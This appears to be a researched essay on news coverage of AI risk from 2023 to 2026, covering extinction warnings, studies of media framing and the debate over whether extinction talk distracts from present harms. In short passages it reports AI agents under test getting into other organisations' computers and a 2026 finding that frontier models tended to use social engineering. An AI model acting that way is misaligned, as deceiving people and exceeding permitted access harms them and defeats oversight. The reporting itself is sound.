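On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how likely extinction was, and in Entman's terms the statement named a problem but left out the cause and the remedy. The omission was deliberate; Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

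More than 350 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it required nothing of the labs. The pause letter had few signatures from the leading labs, perhaps because it would have required them to stop work.

The organisers and the press described the signatories differently. The Center for AI Safety called them "Top AI Scientists" in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the *New York Times* called them "industry leaders", and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) called them executives. Each description fits some of the people on the list. Readers tend to treat a warning from scientists as a finding, but to suspect a commercial motive when the same warning comes from executives.

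Some reporters raised that question. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the centre's funding opaque and suggested a link between the campaign and executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say when lawmakers wrote the rules. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. These motives may explain why some executives signed, but not why Hinton, who had just given up his job, and many professors with no AI product to sell also did.

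The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely and extreme cases, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed bias and privacy as concerns, partly in answer to critics who said that talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

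Much of the coverage again focused on Musk. Sunak interviewed him on stage after the summit, and several outlets led with Musk's prediction that AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary.

### How the news about danger changed

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. It excludes sites that require a subscription, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, so its results don't continue the series from Vicsek and colleagues, and a difference between the two studies may reflect the outlets more than the date.

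The average number of articles rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT's release to 842 a month after it. The researchers write in the abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but in the text that the number of articles was more than six times higher. The monthly averages support the lower figure (842 / 132 = 6.4). Even that may be too high, since the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Growth also varied widely between outlets. BuzzFeed published about three times as many articles as before, while only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months.

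To find mentions of danger, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that recognises "semantic frames", which are much smaller than the frames in Entman's definition. A semantic frame is a standard situation that a word brings to mind. For example, "warn" brings to mind the frame *Warning*, which has a speaker and a topic. The researchers chose 19 frames related to danger, including *Weapon*, *Theft* and *Being at risk*, and looked for them in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

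The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because there were many more articles overall, the number with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Part of the increase in the share may have come from articles discussing AI at greater length, which gives more chances to find a danger frame. The average number of mentions of AI per article rose from 8.8 to 11.8. Danger frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all semantic frames in sentences about AI, a measure that avoids this problem.

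*Warning* grew fastest, from 37 uses to 845, which tripled its share. *Weapon* went from 55 uses to 425, but its share hardly changed.

A sentence can contain a danger frame even if the writer doesn't consider AI dangerous, such as one about software that finds patients at risk of a heart attack. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 sentences with danger frames from before the release and 200 from after it, and marked whether AI was the source of the danger. One had a background in computer science and the other in social science. They agreed on about 80% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.68 for the earlier sample and 0.64 for the later one.

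| Danger from AI, out of 200 sentences | Computer scientist, before | Computer scientist, after | Social scientist, before | Social scientist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or broad | 26 | 56 | 32 | 61 |
| Existential | 23 | 33 | 21 | 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| Jobs | 6 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 70 (35%) | 128 (64%) | 62 (31%) | 135 (67.5%) |

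Sentences that presented AI as the danger roughly doubled, and sentences in which AI helped against a danger became less common. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change to mentions of fraud, abuse and similar uses, such as exam cheating and sophisticated email scams, and to mentions of unspecified "AI risks".

Among sentences that presented AI as a danger, the share about existential danger fell from about a third to about a quarter. The rest of these sentences in the later sample were about other dangers or none in particular, so the rise from 35% to 64% does not measure growth in coverage of extinction.

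In the researchers' table, however, vague threats account for more of the increase than fraud does. They make up 30 of the 58 additional sentences in the computer scientist's coding and 29 of the 73 in the social scientist's. Existential danger accounts for 10 and 14, and crime and cheating for 8 and 12. The differences between these last two categories are small enough to be due to chance, so the table can't show which grew more. Some of the vague sentences may also have been about extinction, since a journalist who wrote about "the risks of AI" in May 2023 could easily have had Hinton's warning in mind.

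The sites mentioned extinction more often in absolute terms. The number of danger frames grew more than ninefold, and a larger share of the sentences containing them were about existential danger. These figures suggest that the sites published roughly 14 times as many sentences about existential danger as in the previous six months. The estimate is based on small samples, but even half that increase would be large. The number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100, but their share of all articles stayed at about 1.9%.

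The collection ends one day after the extinction statement, so it contains almost no coverage of the statement and none of the summit. Both events probably made existential danger more prominent in the coverage, at least for a while.

### "Existential risk" in British newspapers

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that contained both "existential risk" and a term for AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a noticeable rise from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007, an average of about one a month, though they were not spread evenly. She describes the discussion as exploding in 2023.

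The people newspapers quoted on AI risk changed between 2012 and 2023. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees and two colleagues founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Some tabloids called it a centre for *Terminator* studies. Newspapers regularly quoted Rees and Nick Bostrom after that, and Musk from 2015. All three were outsiders to the AI industry or had only recently invested in it. In 2023 the warnings came from people like Hinton and Altman, who had built the technology.

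The search misses articles about extinction that never use the academic phrase, and some of the growth may reflect only a change in vocabulary. Not everyone in the articles predicted doom. Rees, one of the main figures in Nerlich's account, told the *Sunday Telegraph* in 2022 that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

### Whether reporters spread a panic

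Many critics thought the coverage was too alarming, but they disagreed about who was to blame. Several researchers and journalists interviewed for Columbia Journalism Review blamed the habits of the news business. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University complained of "Hollywood-ification", meaning that the public was getting its idea of AI from films about robots. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, pointed to shrinking newsrooms that depend on web traffic. Others objected to reporters who wrote as if chatbots had thoughts and wishes.

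Ryazanov and colleagues offer some evidence on the last complaint. Sentences that described AI as thinking, believing or speaking rose from 190 to 1,011 after ChatGPT's release, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. The earlier share was high partly because of a popular kind of article about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology news, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that two small, overlapping communities were behind most of the warnings and that reporters seldom told their audiences so. One is the rationalists, who gathered around the website LessWrong and try to improve human reasoning. Many of them have long regarded advanced AI as the greatest danger to humanity. The other is the effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can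 do the most good. Some of them conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies devoting a great deal of money and many careers to reducing it.

Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is about money. She says three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, and readers of a story about the pause letter could reasonably want to know that. Her claim that reporters rarely mentioned the donors is harder to assess because she gives examples rather than a count.

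Weiss-Blatt's accusation is in some tension with Merchant's. If talk of doom is advertising, it benefits the companies, but the people she describes mostly want to slow the companies down or stop them. One possible link is that the executives got their fears from the same community. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He was claiming credit for his own website, but several of those leaders have acknowledged the influence.

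Journalists whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed defended the emphasis on danger. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that one of the main purposes of news is to hold people accountable, which congratulating a company on its AI does not do. Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it might act on its own and improve very quickly. Karen Hao, who has reported critically on AI companies for years, said that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones. A *Guardian* journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as a companion article on best-case scenarios.

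Hendrycks told Roose it was a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers", and that many people in the field had expressed concern in private. The range of people who signed the statement gives his claim some support. So does a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. But only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

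A small community could have started the discussion and still be right about the danger. Knowing who pays for a warning helps readers decide how carefully to check it, but doesn't show whether it is true. The same applies to good news about AI. In the sample from 2021 and 2022, Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles whose only sources had a stake in the product under discussion, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that quoted no one with such a stake.

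## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Researchers who had spent years documenting biased and badly built software responded quickly to the warnings of spring 2023, arguing that talk of extinction took attention away from harms AI was already causing. People have repeated and denied this claim ever since, usually without evidence, although parts of it can be tested.

### The claim

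On 31 March 2023, days after the pause letter became news, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and the linguist Emily Bender answered it in a statement for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and accused the signatories of ignoring three harms: the exploitation of workers and taking of people's data by companies, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

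The accusation is slightly too strong, since the signatories had asked about propaganda and called for watermarking, which helps identify synthetic media. The reply makes a better point about blame. A report that a chatbot "decided" to lie leaves out the company that trained and released it. Gebru and colleagues asked for laws that would make the builders disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products put out.

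*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial published in *Nature* on 29 June 2023, compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It complained that debates about harms such as biased welfare decisions and autocratic states' use of facial recognition were "being starved of oxygen". The editorial argued that this mattered partly because governments that believe AI is all-powerful will race to build it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Its other reason was that if the warnings come from executives, executives get to decide who counts as an expert.

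Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that people can in theory worry about both extinction and present harms, but that "money and attention are finite". He said the signatories of the extinction statement had conceded this by asking for a "priority".

The complaint predates 2023. Calo co-wrote a *Nature* article in 2016 about a blind spot in AI research, and *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, describes experts who feared that stories about superintelligence distracted the public from pressing issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers.

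These writers make at least five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What extinction talk supposedly does | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Lowers public concern about present harms | Experiments that show people extinction stories and then measure their concern |
| Takes space in the press | Counts of stories about each danger, and of stories that editors turned down |
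| Takes money | Grants to groups that work on present harms, compared with what they would otherwise have received |
| Takes lawmakers' time | Bills, hearings and staff hours, and whether work on present harms stalled |
| Serves companies' interests | Internal documents, and companies' positions on binding rules |

Talk of extinction could distract the public, policymakers, both or neither. For example, a headline about extinction might take up a minister's time without making readers any less worried about bias.

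### Public concern

The main test of the first claim is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced them for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

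One group of participants read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each in five headlines with short lead texts. A control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that their tone would be the same.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings relative to the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

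| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

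The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last four rows would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051).

In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The third study didn't reproduce it, and its margin of error, calculated from the published p-value, makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the two results differ by more than chance usually produces. The third study had no British participants, and it asked everyone to rate every kind of outcome, whereas the second showed each person one statement per category. Either change could have affected the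 result. Most likely the drop was a fluke, since a large set of tests usually produces a few.

In all four groups of the third study, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction would be far worse than biased software, so some participants may have been picturing something milder than extinction, or not picturing much at all. The ratings also don't quite justify the researchers' summary that people are "much more concerned" about present harms, because people can worry more about a harm they consider less likely.

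The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job loss. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants were paid to read five headlines and answered straight away.

The comparison with a control group also doesn't test part of what the critics fear. Calo worries that stories about extinction replace stories about wrongful arrests, but the experiment gave extinction headlines to people who would otherwise have read nothing, so the headlines didn't replace any stories about arrests. Comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to the critics' point. People using a rating scale can also mark every risk as serious, without having to choose among them as a legislature with forty sitting days left must.

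Hoes described the result modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts the finding as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

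### Press space, money and lawmakers' time

Few studies have directly tested the claim about the press. The University of Washington's press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, about a paper by academic ethicists, accuses tech leaders of monopolising the discussion and reporters of helping them. That accusation doesn't fit well with the count by Ryazanov and colleagues, who found that existential risk made up a smaller share of sentences about danger from AI after ChatGPT's release. But their data end too early to include most coverage of the extinction statement.

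The fullest evidence on money and politics is a set of indicators that Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, compiled in late 2023. He describes himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He found that policies, search interest, Twitter followers and grants related to present harms mostly had not declined after extinction became a mainstream topic.

In politics, Grunewald's main example of attention to present harms was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy since June. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related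 to extinction and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. He thought it natural, though, for an international meeting to discuss global dangers.

The Ford Foundation increased its grants to Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, from $0.57 million over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly four times as much per year. It also increased its grants to DAIR from about $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

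Grunewald measured search interest using Google data from January 2022 onwards and a statistical model meant to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. The table gives five of his fourteen topics. The middle column shows the estimated change in searches for each topic when interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (SD).

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction (95% interval) | Change after extinction became prominent |
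|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 SD (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 SD |
| AI ethics | −0.1 SD (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 SD |
| Copyright | −0.3 SD (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 SD |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 SD (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 SD |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 SD (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 SD |

Grunewald names copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion that interest in present harms did not fall. But his interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero, although the effect is small. Interest clearly rose in only two cases, a critic of extinction talk and a critics' organisation. Perhaps readers of news about extinction looked up the critics quoted in it, while slightly fewer people looked up the subjects those critics care about. The model is too simple to support much of a theory either way, and Grunewald himself calls his evidence weak.

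More fundamentally, a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the extinction debate. Suppose foundations gave groups that work on bias $20 million a year before the debate and $30 million after it. If they would have given $40 million without the debate, it cost those groups $10 million a year even though their income rose by half. Interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT, so the numbers would likely have risen whether or not there was any distraction. The groups' share of all AI funding could also have fallen while the amount grew, but Grunewald did not measure that share. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the letters.

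A better test would compare funders or parliaments that took up the extinction debate with similar ones that ignored it. The indicators rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but without such a comparison they can't rule out a moderate loss.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on Grunewald and adds a case from California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harms from the most advanced AI models. He objected that SB 1047 overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but the facts about the bills are easy to check.

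Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use the same bill, SB 1047, as an example for the other side. They cite critics who say that such proposals steer the American debate towards speculative threats, and that the whole discussion uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources. Both readings could be right. Lawmakers spent much of a year arguing over the bill, and California passed laws on present harms anyway. Nobody has shown which other bills the legislature would have considered in that time.

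Bareis and colleagues are less convincing about American policy. They say the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped make existential risk central to it. But Andreessen has publicly attacked the idea of existential risk from AI, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which covered both bias and dangerous capabilities.

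### Companies' interests

The claim about companies has probably been the most popular version, and critics still make it. In April 2026, the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* described the critics' theory that a public fixated on apocalypse overlooks the damage the companies are already doing. Tech leaders answer that they are warning people about what is coming and that safety matters to them both now and later. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

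One of the two motives in these accounts is advertising, since saying a product might end the world makes it seem impressive. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-4 contains an alarming story about the model but leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people who ran the test. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story almost word for word.

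The other motive is to avoid expensive rules. Calo thought that most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere, but he pointed out that a hypothetical danger costs a company much less than a present one. A company has to spend money now to reduce bias, pollution or job loss, whereas he predicted that it would pay for vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories to "mitigate the risk of extinction". Alex Hanna and Bender made a related charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that corporate labs publish poor research that misdirects regulators, and that the companies got away with "toothless" voluntary commitments in the summer of 2023.

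Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries under threat of regulation usually play down their dangers, as tobacco and energy companies did. A company that frightens the public invites stricter rules. They also doubt that talk of extinction attracted investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion in 2023.

SB 1047 is a partial test of the claim that AI companies want lawmakers to concentrate on extreme dangers. The bill would have turned talk of those dangers into testing requirements and legal liability, so companies that wanted this focus would have had reason to welcome it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Their opposition counts against the broad version of the claim, but not against Calo, who had predicted that companies would like the talk and not the rules. Even proof that companies raised extinction to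 distract people wouldn't show that anyone was distracted.

### Whether worries reinforce each other

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers extinction from AI a serious danger, thinks people should normally assume that a claim of distraction is false, because telling someone a new reason to fear a technology seldom makes the old reasons seem weaker and more often makes them seem stronger. The increase of 0.18 points in the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi fits this, though the later and larger study found only smaller increases that could be due to chance. Mowshowitz allows for exceptions when a fixed budget forces a choice, and in politics, where an opponent can pick the weakest item on a list of worries and ignore the rest.

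A second argument that the two concerns reinforce each other is that their remedies overlap. In their *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. The disclosure and liability rules that DAIR wanted would make it easier to investigate dangerous models as well as biased ones. But the overlap is only partial. Swoboda and colleagues admit that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

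Arvind Narayanan of AI Snake Oil once believed that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, but later said publicly that he had been wrong. He considered individuals and politics separately, and thought that neither had been distracted. In his view, campaigners on extinction risk and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, starting with Biden's executive order on AI, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

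Critics can fairly reply that this does little to answer their complaint about who gets heard. Nature quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who objected that the industry's letters were drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert. A summit could give equal time to bias and extinction and still invite mostly executives, which no measure of public concern would detect.

Much of the disagreement depends on how large the danger is. If extinction from AI is a fantasy, any time legislators spend on it is wasted, even if it takes nothing from other problems. If the danger is real, Nature's advice to stop talking about it could be a terrible mistake. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the journal failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. Grunewald reached a similar view and concluded that the distraction argument was itself a distraction.

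### The reverse question

Conversely, attention to bias, jobs and chatbots might lower concern about loss of control. No published study seems to have tested this directly. Hoes and Gilardi have data that could test it, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential ones. They plot that group's ratings but report no estimate of the effect. Their conclusion is about whether talk of existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms, and the answer may not be the same in both directions.

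It is at least as plausible that talk of present harms distracts from extinction. Someone who learns that the trouble with AI is skewed data may conclude that an audit will fix it. Present harms also have victims whom reporters can interview, so they could easily fill the ten minutes a news programme has for AI. Mowshowitz makes a political version of this argument, saying that disputes over bias have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials stop listening before anyone mentions loss of control. He offers this as an observation from Washington rather than a measurement.

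The evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that talk of extinction does not distract from present harms. A survey analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), finds that people who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry more about misinformation. This correlation may only reflect that some people worry more than others about everything. Chuan and colleagues also found that discussion of threats and ethics rose together in the newspaper coverage they counted.

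*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an experiment. It tested messages about different dangers on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. It also reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the letters and the summit of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. It concludes that campaigners who fear catastrophe should talk about everyday harms, because this would create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

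Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and their test measured which message moves people but not how it affects their other worries. A mother who joins a campaign because of a chatbot story might go on to support limits on the most capable systems, or she might be satisfied with an age check and stop campaigning. To find out, a researcher could show the chatbot story to one group of parents and nothing to another, then ask both groups some months later about machines that nobody can switch off.

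## 2024 to 2026: jobs, electricity, chatbots and AI agents

The argument over distraction was mostly about extinction versus present harms. From 2024, the list of present harms grew to include concerns that had little in common: fake recordings of politicians, chatbots that teenagers confided in, electricity bills, and graduates who couldn't find work. In 2026, AI companies themselves reported that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computers.

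### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Countries with about half of the world's population held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI fakes to disrupt them. In January, after surveying about 1,500 experts, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

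Few other cases in 2024 were as clear. Meta reported in December that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified during the main elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers can only count the fakes they recognise. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion from 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* had collected. Half of them were not meant to deceive anyone. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought most of the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to make without AI.

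Warnings about deepfakes may have done some of the damage they were meant to prevent, because a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake once the audience has heard of deepfakes. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was an AI fake.

Sexual fakes had the clearest victims. In January 2024 users of X spread AI-made pornographic images of Taylor Swift, and one post drew 47 million views before the platform acted. Schoolchildren made similar pictures of their classmates. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

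### From "safety" to "security"

California's SB 1047 was the most prominent American attempt to turn the warnings of 2023 into law. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. Developers could also have faced legal action if they neglected precautions and the model contributed to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

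Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported SB 1047, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of which opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Most opponents warned that the bill would drive start-ups out of California and discourage people from publishing free models. They didn't dispute that AI could one day kill large numbers of people. A voter could therefore follow the dispute without hearing much about how a model might escape control. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Wiener introduced a narrower one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

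Governments changed their vocabulary at about the same time. The meeting at Bletchley Park was called the AI Safety Summit, the one in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi a year later the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Vice President Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

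When Britain renamed its AI institute, it dropped bias from the official list of dangers but kept loss of control. The institute continued to test whether models would act against their operators' wishes. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that in August 2026 the institute found models from Anthropic and OpenAI inclined to use social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information. The speeches in Paris, however, gave the impression that governments now saw AI mainly as an investment.

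### What the news warned about until October 2024

There are good counts of which AI dangers the news covered up to late 2024. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to summarise every harm that an article attributed to AI, and then to sort the harms into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

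| Category | What it includes | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Mental health, over-reliance, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, systems with harmful aims | 7.2% |
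| Environmental | Electricity, water, mining | 1.9% |

The 7.2% is a share of the articles that mention a harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the collection. An article can belong to several categories.

The ranking covers only six of the twelve categories the researchers defined, because GPT-4o was bad at recognising the others. The excluded categories include the concentration of power, which Gebru and other critics of the focus on extinction consider among the most important dangers. Even for some of the six, more than a third of the model's labels differed from those of the human coders. Allaham and colleagues say that most of its mistakes were plausible alternatives and that only 15% of the labels were plainly wrong. The large gaps in the table are probably real, but the order of content safety and existential risk could easily be an artefact of the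 method.

Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, where about 9% of articles mentioned it, compared with 6.7% in North America. The researchers used a fact-checking website's ratings to classify outlets by their politics. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Left-wing outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4% of articles compared with 0.7% for right-wing outlets. In Oceania, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of their articles, but the sample contained very few articles from them.

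A second paper used the same news database and period, so it isn't independent confirmation. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 12,385 articles from six countries and sorted the harms into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. GPT-4o agreed with the human coders much more often in this study. Four of the categories show how far the countries differed:

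| Share of each country's articles | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 35% | 29% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious use | 31% | 38% | 39% | 35% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 21% | 16% | 26% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 15% | 19% |

This study groups existential risk with more ordinary problems, such as chatbots that give wrong answers, under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The category appeared in 20% of the American articles, but that figure doesn't measure coverage of loss of control alone. Within the category, left-wing American outlets tended to write about crude safeguards that users could easily get around, while right-wing outlets tended to write about catastrophes that might end humanity.

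In the United States, discrimination appeared in 36% of the articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing ones. The examples show that the two sides were complaining about different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that right-wing outlets were more concerned about bias. Conservative outlets objected that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported that police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. The right-wing figure also comes from only about 460 articles.

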